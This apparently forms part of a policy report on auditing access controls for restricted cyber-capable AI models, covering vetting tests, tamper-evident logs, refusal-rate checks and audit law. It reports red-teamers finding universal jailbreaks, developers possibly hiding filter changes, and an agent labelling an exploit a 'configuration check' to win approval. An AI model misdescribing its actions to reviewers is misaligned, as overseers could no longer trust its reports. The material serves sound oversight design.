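The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has used this method on subsidized health insurance. *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) describes how GAO investigators invented 20 people and applied for coverage in their names. The federal marketplace initially approved 19 of them for 2025. The investigators dropped the other application when a broker stopped responding.

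Four of the invented people had also applied for late 2024 coverage. The two who used the website failed the online identity check at first, then passed after sending fictitious documents. Nobody requested identity documents from the two who applied through brokers. In one case, the marketplace said it had verified an applicant's income from documents that the GAO had never sent.

Since the weaknesses depended on the route, an auditor should test every route into a restricted model. Anthropic lets customers apply with an Anthropic account or link an account from a cloud provider or another company's platform. A check that works for direct customers might fail for those referred by a platform.

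The false applications could include one from a small testing firm registered only six months ago, one with an expired accreditation, and one that claims a real vulnerability credit belonging to another company. Each should have one known defect, so that a wrong approval shows which check failed. Some valid applications are also needed to catch reviewers who reject everyone. The GAO used counterfeit documents, and a private auditor shouldn't do the same without legal advice, but business applications can test much of the process without forged identity documents.

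Twenty correct rejections in 20 tests would be encouraging, but they would show with 95% confidence only that reviewers would approve fewer than about 14% of similar applications. The GAO likewise warns that its results illustrate possible weaknesses but don't represent all applicants.

### Leavers and borrowed accounts

The developer's records list user accounts, so they may not show that someone has left a customer's company. The auditor needs a list of leavers from the customer's payroll or personnel records. An article by an auditor, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, describes the usual test, which is to choose a sample of departed employees and confirm that the company revoked their access during the period and documented it. The auditor should also compare the time each person's access was removed with their last working day and check whether anyone used the account in between.

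API keys need a separate check. When someone leaves, a company may close their single sign-on account within minutes, while a key they copied keeps working until it expires.

Even when an account belongs to a current employee with a verified identity, that employee may not be the one using it. A tester might lend a security key to a colleague, or malware might take over a session after a valid login. Software that sends requests through an API may run without a person at the keyboard.

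The wrong person can also gain control of an account when someone registers a login device in a separate session from the identity check. In that case, NIST requires another confirmation that the applicant is present, such as a one-time code or a comparison with the earlier biometric sample. If an applicant passes the identity check on Monday and someone registers a security key on Thursday with no further check, that key could belong to anyone who had the applicant's password. An auditor can look in every sampled account for devices registered in a separate session without this confirmation.

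Later misuse is harder to detect. The auditor can search for simultaneous sessions in distant cities or compare activity with staff shifts, and the developer could ask a random sample of users for a new selfie. None of these checks would catch a verified tester who types requests on behalf of a criminal.

Client work makes it even harder to see who is behind a request. A criminal who hired an approved security firm to "test" somebody else's network would never log in, and the developer would see ordinary work by an approved customer.

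The auditor has to start from the firm's contracts and invoices, choose some clients, and match each job to signed permission from the owner of the system tested. The auditor may also find unapproved client work in the invoices, which Anthropic treats as grounds for removal from the program. For more direct evidence, the auditor could make a test purchase, posing as a new client and asking the firm to test a server that the auditor owns through another company, without offering proof of permission. The firm should refuse until it has that proof.

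### How a log can reveal later changes

Logs are much less useful if the people under investigation can rewrite them without detection. Protection usually relies on a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the data. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, and finding another text with the same hash is practically impossible.

In a hash chain, every entry depends on the one before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, builds its log this way:

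1. The system gives the new entry a sequence number.
2. It combines the previous entry's hash, the sequence number and the new entry's content, then calculates a hash of the result.
3. It stores both hashes with the entry.
4. To check the log, a program recalculates every hash from the beginning and reports the first mismatch.

If someone changes entry 2 in a log of five, the entry no longer matches its hash. If they also replace that hash, it no longer matches the copy in entry 3. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later entry.

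An administrator with full control of the log could rewrite the hash chain. Regularly giving the latest hash to an outsider, perhaps every hour, defends against this. A rewritten chain would then conflict with a hash the outsider already holds, although entries since the last handover would still be unprotected. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that even if a log allows only new entries, people still have to trust the operator if the operator runs it.

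Outside copies of the hash would work well with customer-controlled storage. A hospital could keep its conversations in its own cloud account and send only the latest hash to Anthropic or an auditor. The recipient couldn't read patient records from the hash, but the hospital could no longer alter an earlier entry unnoticed.

Hash chains can also still be verified after old conversations are deleted. The aiAuthZ system erases the encrypted content of old entries but keeps a hash of that content and the decision about it, so the chain still passes the check. With this design, an auditor who arrived after Anthropic's 30-day deletion could confirm that a request was made and whether the system allowed it, but could not read the request itself.

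### Checking one entry without reading the rest

Recalculating a whole chain is slow when the log is large. A Merkle tree lets the auditor check a single entry instead. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* explains the method with four records:

1. A program hashes records 1 to 4, which gives hashes A, B, D and F.
2. It hashes A and B together to get C, and D and F together to get G.
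3. It hashes C and G together to get H, the "tree head".

The developer gives H to the auditor. Months later, the auditor wants to know whether record 3 is still in the log and unchanged, so the developer supplies the record along with hashes F and C. The auditor hashes record 3 to get D, combines D with F to get G, and combines C with G. If the result matches the H from months ago, nobody has changed the record. The auditor doesn't need to read the other three records, which could contain another customer's secrets.

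Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to this proof, so four records need two extra hashes and a million need 20. The method also suits a log whose operator nobody fully trusts. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, propose that auditors repeatedly challenge the operator to prove that old events are still present and today's log is consistent with earlier versions. According to *Right to History* (2026), their work showed that a log of 80 million events needs only about 3 KB of proof.

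### Finding entries that nobody wrote

Hash chains and Merkle trees don't reveal requests that never reached the log. If faulty software skips the logging step, the next entry takes the next number and the chain shows no gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents one of these protected logs for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Finding entries missing from a log requires a second record that the system that keeps the log doesn't control. *Hearsay* (2026) describes keeping a ledger of every model request and reply outside the agent's own software. A program compares this ledger with the agent's log to find entries that are missing from the log (present only in the ledger) and entries that were invented or rewritten (present only in the log).

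Billing records are an obvious second record for a restricted model. The developer wants payment for every request, and customers have reason to object to charges for requests they didn't send. For example, a developer might bill for 10,000 requests and have 9,965 log entries, so 35 seem to be missing. Matching them one by one could show that 60 billed requests have no log entry and 25 log entries have no charge. The 25 may be blocked requests that customers don't pay for, but the developer would need to explain the 60.

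If blocked requests are free, an auditor can't use billing records to check whether any are missing from the log, and blocked requests may be the ones that matter most in an investigation. A customer's network records could help with this check. They should be especially useful for GPT-6 Cyber, because its API accepts only approved network addresses by default.

The auditor can also test the logs by sending harmless, unusually worded requests over several weeks from approved accounts that look like any others, and noting the time of each. The developer then has to produce the matching log entries. If the auditor sends 299 requests and the developer finds all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that the log misses fewer than 1% of requests sent in the same way. If any entry is missing, the claim that the developer logs every request is false.

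Requests sent through Codex, the API and a cloud provider may pass through different software, so a logging fault may affect only one route. Each route needs its own planted requests, because 299 successful API tests would be little evidence that logging works on the other two.

### Refusal tests as access tests

Completion rates can also show whether access tiers work. On OpenAI's set of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary access and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. If an account should have only ordinary access but gets many of these requests completed, it is probably reaching a restricted model.

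Suppose the auditor sends 20 of the requests from an ordinary account and each has an independent 1.5% chance of completion. The probability of exactly *k* completions is:

C(20, *k*) × 0.015ᵏ × 0.985²⁰⁻ᵏ

C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* requests from 20. Adding the probabilities for five or more completions shows that an ordinary account would reach five by chance about once in 100,000 trials. If the auditor tested 1,000 ordinary accounts, the chance of any false alarm would be about 1%. An account that was reaching GPT-5.6-Cyber would almost certainly complete at least five requests. For GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed 57.3% of the set, the chance of completing at least five would be about 99.9%.

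This works only if the attempts are independent, so each should use a different request, chosen at random. The 1.5% is an average over many requests, and it might come from a few that Sol always answers. An auditor who repeated one of those requests 20 times could get 20 completions from a properly restricted account.

This set is almost useless for detecting unauthorized access to Daybreak Blue, where Sol completed 2.0%, because distinguishing 2.0% from 1.5% would take thousands of requests. The auditor would do better with requests that the model answers when the filter is off. The hacking puzzles used by Kassianik and colleagues are promising because Sol solved far more of them after verification.

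The most useful accounts to test are those that should have just lost access, such as the account of a departed tester, a Red Team company that is one user over its limit, or a Daybreak user who has removed their last hardware key. On the same day, the auditor should send the same requests from an approved account to confirm that the responses still differ between tiers.

The auditor would need access to OpenAI's request set, or have to build a new one and measure both kinds of account on it first. Written permission is also important, because the stricter safeguards for flagged accounts could hide a real fault.

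### Proving which model produced the results

All of these tests assume that the auditor's account reaches the same system as a customer's. A developer could, by mistake or on purpose, give the auditor a stricter filter. Zhao and colleagues recommend recording the model, its tools and the version of every control for each run, then comparing them with those in force. But if the developer supplies this information, the auditor still has to trust the developer.

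Trusted hardware could provide better evidence. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't normally read or change, and sign a statement of what is running there. Engineers call this attestation, but it comes from the hardware and is quite different from the promises that customers attest to. OpenAI already relies on a simple version when it checks a hardware security key's signed information about its model. For a refusal test, the process could work like this:

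1. The developer and auditor agree on a test program. The developer supplies hashes of the model file, system prompt and filter settings that customers use.
2. The auditor sends the test requests in encrypted form, with a new random number.
3. The hardware hashes the test program as it loads. The program hashes the model and settings, then runs the test.
4. The hardware signs a statement that includes these hashes, the random number and a hash of the results.
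5. The auditor checks the signature with the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with those from step 1.

Any change to the model or settings would produce a different hash. The random number prevents the developer from reusing a statement from an earlier test. The arrangement could also help testers who want to keep their requests secret, because the developer couldn't read them. It would still prevent the auditor from copying the model.

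The signed statement covers only that test. To prove that customers receive the same configuration, the developer would need similar statements from the machines that serve them, including any that run the filter separately. A large model may run on many chips, all of which need protection. The auditor also has to trust the chip maker and assume that nobody has broken into the protected area.

### Did the approval cover the action?

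To test human sign-off, the auditor matches each action to an approval. The approval must come before the action, be given by someone with authority, and cover the same target and activity.

Zhao and colleagues work through an invented case in which a person must approve every external email with an attachment before an AI agent sends it. For one email, an authorization server recorded the approval at 10:02:11, with the recipient and a hash of the attachment. The mail gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient at 10:02:15, so the email followed the policy.

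For another email, the agent's chat interface recorded that a user had clicked to confirm, but the authorization server logged no approval. If the server's log is complete, this email alone disproves the claim that every email followed the policy. The company lost the server's log for the hour in which a third email was sent, so an auditor cannot determine whether that email followed the policy.

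In the hospital's test of its patient portal, an equally specific approval would name the server, the permitted exploit and the hours when the tester may use it. A general approval to "continue testing" could cover almost anything the agent does next. The auditor should also check with the hospital that the approver had authority over the portal on that date, because a job title in a log doesn't prove it.

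Small differences between clocks can matter. In the email example, approval and delivery were four seconds apart. If the two systems' clocks differed by more than that, the auditor couldn't be sure which came first.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes the fields that compliance guides expect in a record of an agent's action, including the agent's identity, the person who authorized the action and the operation itself. The system should create the record when the event happens, because a record reconstructed later may describe the approvals that should have happened instead of those that did.

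Work without a record of approval may still have been properly authorized, as the PCAOB notes about payments. If the rule required written approval, the auditor should still count the missing record as a deviation, then investigate whether the work was unauthorized.

### Detecting routine approval

An approver who signs off on everything without reading it can still leave perfect records. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that records can't establish what an approver understood, but the auditor can gather indirect evidence of it.

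The most direct test is to plant requests that the reviewer should reject, such as an exploit aimed at a server outside the authorized scope. The server should be a decoy the auditor owns, and the system should block the action even if the reviewer approves it. If the reviewer rejects 12 of 20 planted requests, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%. The planted requests should be infrequent and look like ordinary work, because a reviewer who expects a test will probably read more carefully.

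Approval rates are hard to interpret unless the auditor plants some requests that should be rejected. A reviewer who approves 990 of 1,000 real requests may be careless, or the agent may have made only ten unreasonable requests. If the same reviewer approves 18 of 20 planted requests, carelessness becomes much more likely.

The auditor should also compare how long the reviewer takes to decide on short and long requests. Three seconds may be enough to review a familiar one-line command, but it is too little for an unfamiliar 200-line script. If the times are about equal, the reviewer probably isn't reading the long requests. This comparison requires a record of when each request appeared on the screen and when the reviewer decided. A long delay is weak evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may have been doing something else.

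Giving reviewers more information may not solve the problem. In *Hearsay*, readers who received the independent ledger of an agent's run answered no better than before, and most of what they cited from it was the agent's own words. Those readers were examining a record, not approving live actions, but a busy reviewer could easily rely on the agent's description in the same way. If an agent calls an exploit a "configuration check", the reviewer may approve a dangerous command because its description sounds harmless. The auditor should therefore compare what the reviewer saw on screen with the command that actually ran.

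## Outside audits so far and what the law requires

Outsiders have tested what OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can do and how well their safeguards resist attack. But there appears to be no public audit of the access conditions for either Daybreak or the Cyber Verification Program.

The three kinds of review provide different information. Suppose a criminal gets Red Team Access with another firm's accreditation. A capability test shows how much the model could help with an attack. A safeguard test shows whether the criminal could also get help that Anthropic prohibits in every tier. Only an audit of access conditions would show how the application was approved and how many others like it were.

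### What outsiders have examined

The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability before release. OpenAI reports that Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute judged that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once it was inside them. Results like these help a developer decide how tightly to restrict a model, but they don't show whether the restrictions work.

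Outsiders also tested Sol's safeguards. Four private organizations started on June 3 and spent more than a month looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests. They used a connection that behaved like the public product but also let them see how the filter labeled each request. The UK institute had similar access and could also read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It found universal jailbreaks for security work in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find more.

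These findings matter for access tiers because an attacker with a working jailbreak may not need a restricted account. But OpenAI gave the testers their access directly, so the tests don't show whether an impostor could get through the application process.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave similar access to government testers at the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both could test early versions of the filters before release, on models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. They also received internal documents, detailed content policies and the filters' scores. Their findings led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards. The testing took place before Anthropic began restricting models for their hacking ability,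 and it didn't cover customer vetting.

The public still knows about access conditions mainly from the developers' own descriptions. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, officials told reporters about additional identity and account security requirements, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). An auditor would have to check that OpenAI applies these requirements to every customer.

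There is a precedent for the deep access this would take. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how employees of the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks studying OpenAI's code and internal documents, interviewed about a dozen staff and wrote a 61-page internal report.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits range from reading a company's policies to inspecting its data centers without warning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit of a leading AI developer can establish. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that promotes such audits.

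| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal information and written statements from the company | Whether one system has glaring problems | Practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
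| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and testing logs, decision records, past incidents and staff from several departments | Whether the company followed its policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, including all training data | Whether the company's important claims are true, despite most attempts at concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
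| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Whether the company complies, even if it is trying to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

For Anthropic's Red Team tier, an AAL-1 auditor could read the entry rules and ask staff how they apply them. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could find out whether reviewers follow those rules, by comparing a sample of approvals with the original evidence. An AAL-2 auditor would still assume that Anthropic wasn't hiding accounts, and ruling that out would take AAL-3 or AAL-4.

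A recent dispute over Daybreak data shows why the level matters. In late October, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue users that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing. Users objected that OpenAI could use their work to train models that would compete with their businesses. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, then told CyberScoop that users could still opt out of model training and that OpenAI would use the data to prevent abuse.

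Users can't check whether OpenAI has trained on Daybreak sessions. An AAL-2 auditor sees only part of the training data, so finding no sessions there wouldn't prove that OpenAI had used none. An AAL-3 auditor sees all of it and could give a much firmer answer.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by the middle of the year with more work on methods and on protecting trade secrets. They expected AAL-3 in early 2027 at best and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading developers and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced.

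The team also wants auditors to specify the model version, safeguard settings and type of access that each conclusion covers, and wants the conclusion to lapse when any of these changes significantly. Restricted models change so often that a conclusion could lapse within weeks.

Audits at all four levels examine the developer. The testing firm usually holds the record of a hospital's permission for a penetration test, so even an AAL-4 audit of Anthropic might not cover it. Anthropic could solve this by giving access only to customers who agree to outside inspection.

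### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The developer has the records an auditor needs and an interest in a favorable report. If it also chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may fear losing next year's contract over a critical report. Brundage and colleagues argue that making payment independent of the result is necessary but doesn't remove this pressure. They want the industry to find other ways of paying auditors, and at AAL-3 they would require funding from someone other than the developer.

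Limiting an auditor's dependence on any one client would also help. Auditors in other fields often consider a client too important once it provides 10% or 15% of their annual fees. An auditor that charged one AI developer $1 million would need at least $10 million in total annual fees to stay within a 10% limit. This could be difficult for a specialist firm because there are few leading AI developers to audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might need a higher limit or more clients outside the field.

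Independent experts are also scarce, because many people who understand these models used to work for the developers or own shares in them. The team would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. Recent employees could still contribute to narrow technical tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI's own funders include current and former staff of AI companies.

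Government testers may depend on a developer's cooperation even without relying on its fees. Anthropic describes its work with CAISI and the UK institute as voluntary. A tester without a legal right to access has reason to stay on good terms with the company.

### Confidentiality and publication

Developers have good reasons to control what an auditor takes away, because the files behind an access tier could include passport details, clients' names and unpatched vulnerabilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored devices, and that only some of the team see the most sensitive material. They also want developers to protect the auditor by promising not to view, keep or train on the auditor's test requests without consent. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion.

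Under the proposal, the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, which would explain any exclusions, including those caused by denied access. The public would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, and the auditor would confirm that the summary was fair.

Access audits should be easier to publish than jailbreak tests, because describing a jailbreak in detail could help an attacker repeat it. Reporting that 6 of 299 approvals lacked the required evidence would help an attacker very little, but a hospital or insurer would learn a lot from it. The auditor could publish the number of accounts checked, the period covered and the faults found under each condition, and leave out customers' names and how reviewers detect false documents.

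### What the laws require

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. Its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. From January 1, 2028, developers must hire an outside auditor every year if they had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

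The audit covers compliance with one section of the act. That section requires a developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, but doesn't mention customer identity checks or access logs. If OpenAI's framework included identity checks for Daybreak Red, the auditor would have to consider whether OpenAI carried them out. Otherwise, the auditor might have no reason to look at them.

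This gives developers an incentive to be vague. An auditor can test a promise to verify every Daybreak Red customer against the records, but a promise of "appropriate access controls" is much harder to break.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk may also exclude much of the misuse that identity checks are supposed to prevent. The harm must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The definition apparently wouldn't cover an attack that a criminal ran personally with an exploit from a restricted model, however great the damage. It could cover an agent that someone left to attack a power grid unsupervised.

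Another provision requires a developer releasing a new model to publish "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on the model's use. This could include rules on who can access a restricted model, although a developer might argue that rules for a small group of customers aren't generally applicable. Even if they are, the developer only has to publish them.

Illinois only partly protects the auditor's independence. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, though the developer can require on-site review and restrict note-taking. In the report, the auditor must describe any significant failures to comply and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. That assessment should require more evidence than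 the company's own statements.

The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It can remove trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must generally describe what it removed and why. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive the redacted version. The auditor only has to decide whether the developer "substantially complied", so a developer could get a favorable report despite some faulty approvals.

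The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A first penalty might cost no more than one AAL-2 audit. Companies of this size may worry more about losing customers after a critical report.

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act don't require independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois act closely follows both laws' definitions, thresholds and structure. Identity checks and logs therefore probably matter under those laws only if a developer includes them in its own framework.

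The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI, part of its AI Act, seem to take a similar approach. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules that generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Customer vetting would most likely fall under these rules as a measure the developer chooses to report. A hospital therefore can't assume that a developer complying with these laws has had an outsider check its access tiers.

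### Government approval of customers in June 2026

For a short time in June, the US government decided who could use some of the most capable models. President Donald Trump had signed an executive order that month on national security vetting of advanced AI systems for up to 30 days before their release. The order described developers' participation as voluntary, and officials were still working out the process.

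Only days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the administration barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic then took both models offline for everyone, possibly because a company can't follow a nationality rule without knowing every user's nationality.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed offline. The same day, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration could use GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI didn't name any of the roughly 20 customers.

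OpenAI objected to government approval as a long-term arrangement. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that officials were choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight." The limits on Sol didn't last long. OpenAI's system card, published on July 9, describes the GPT-5.6 models as broadly available.

Government approval has one clear advantage over a private audit, which is that officials may have intelligence that a respectable-looking company is working for a hostile state. An auditor with only a business registry and a list of certificates would probably miss this. The US government's role in reviewing Specialized Access applications could be useful for the same reason.

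But deciding which customers should have access is different from an audit, which checks who actually had it and whether they met the conditions. The government couldn't tell from its list of about 20 companies whether another company had gained access through a software fault, or whether an approved one had broken the conditions.

Trahan's complaint points to another difference. Without written criteria for choosing the companies, an auditor would have nothing to compare the government's decisions with.

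Governments can also do work much closer to an audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), a US advocacy group, proposes that the federal government itself test developers' models and inspect their safety practices. Officials would check whether each developer follows its framework and whether that framework is good enough, so developers would benefit less from vague promises than they could in Illinois. Accredited private auditors might help later, but only the government could impose binding penalties. Government examiners wouldn't depend on developers for fees, but if they also approved customers, they would be reviewing their own decisions.
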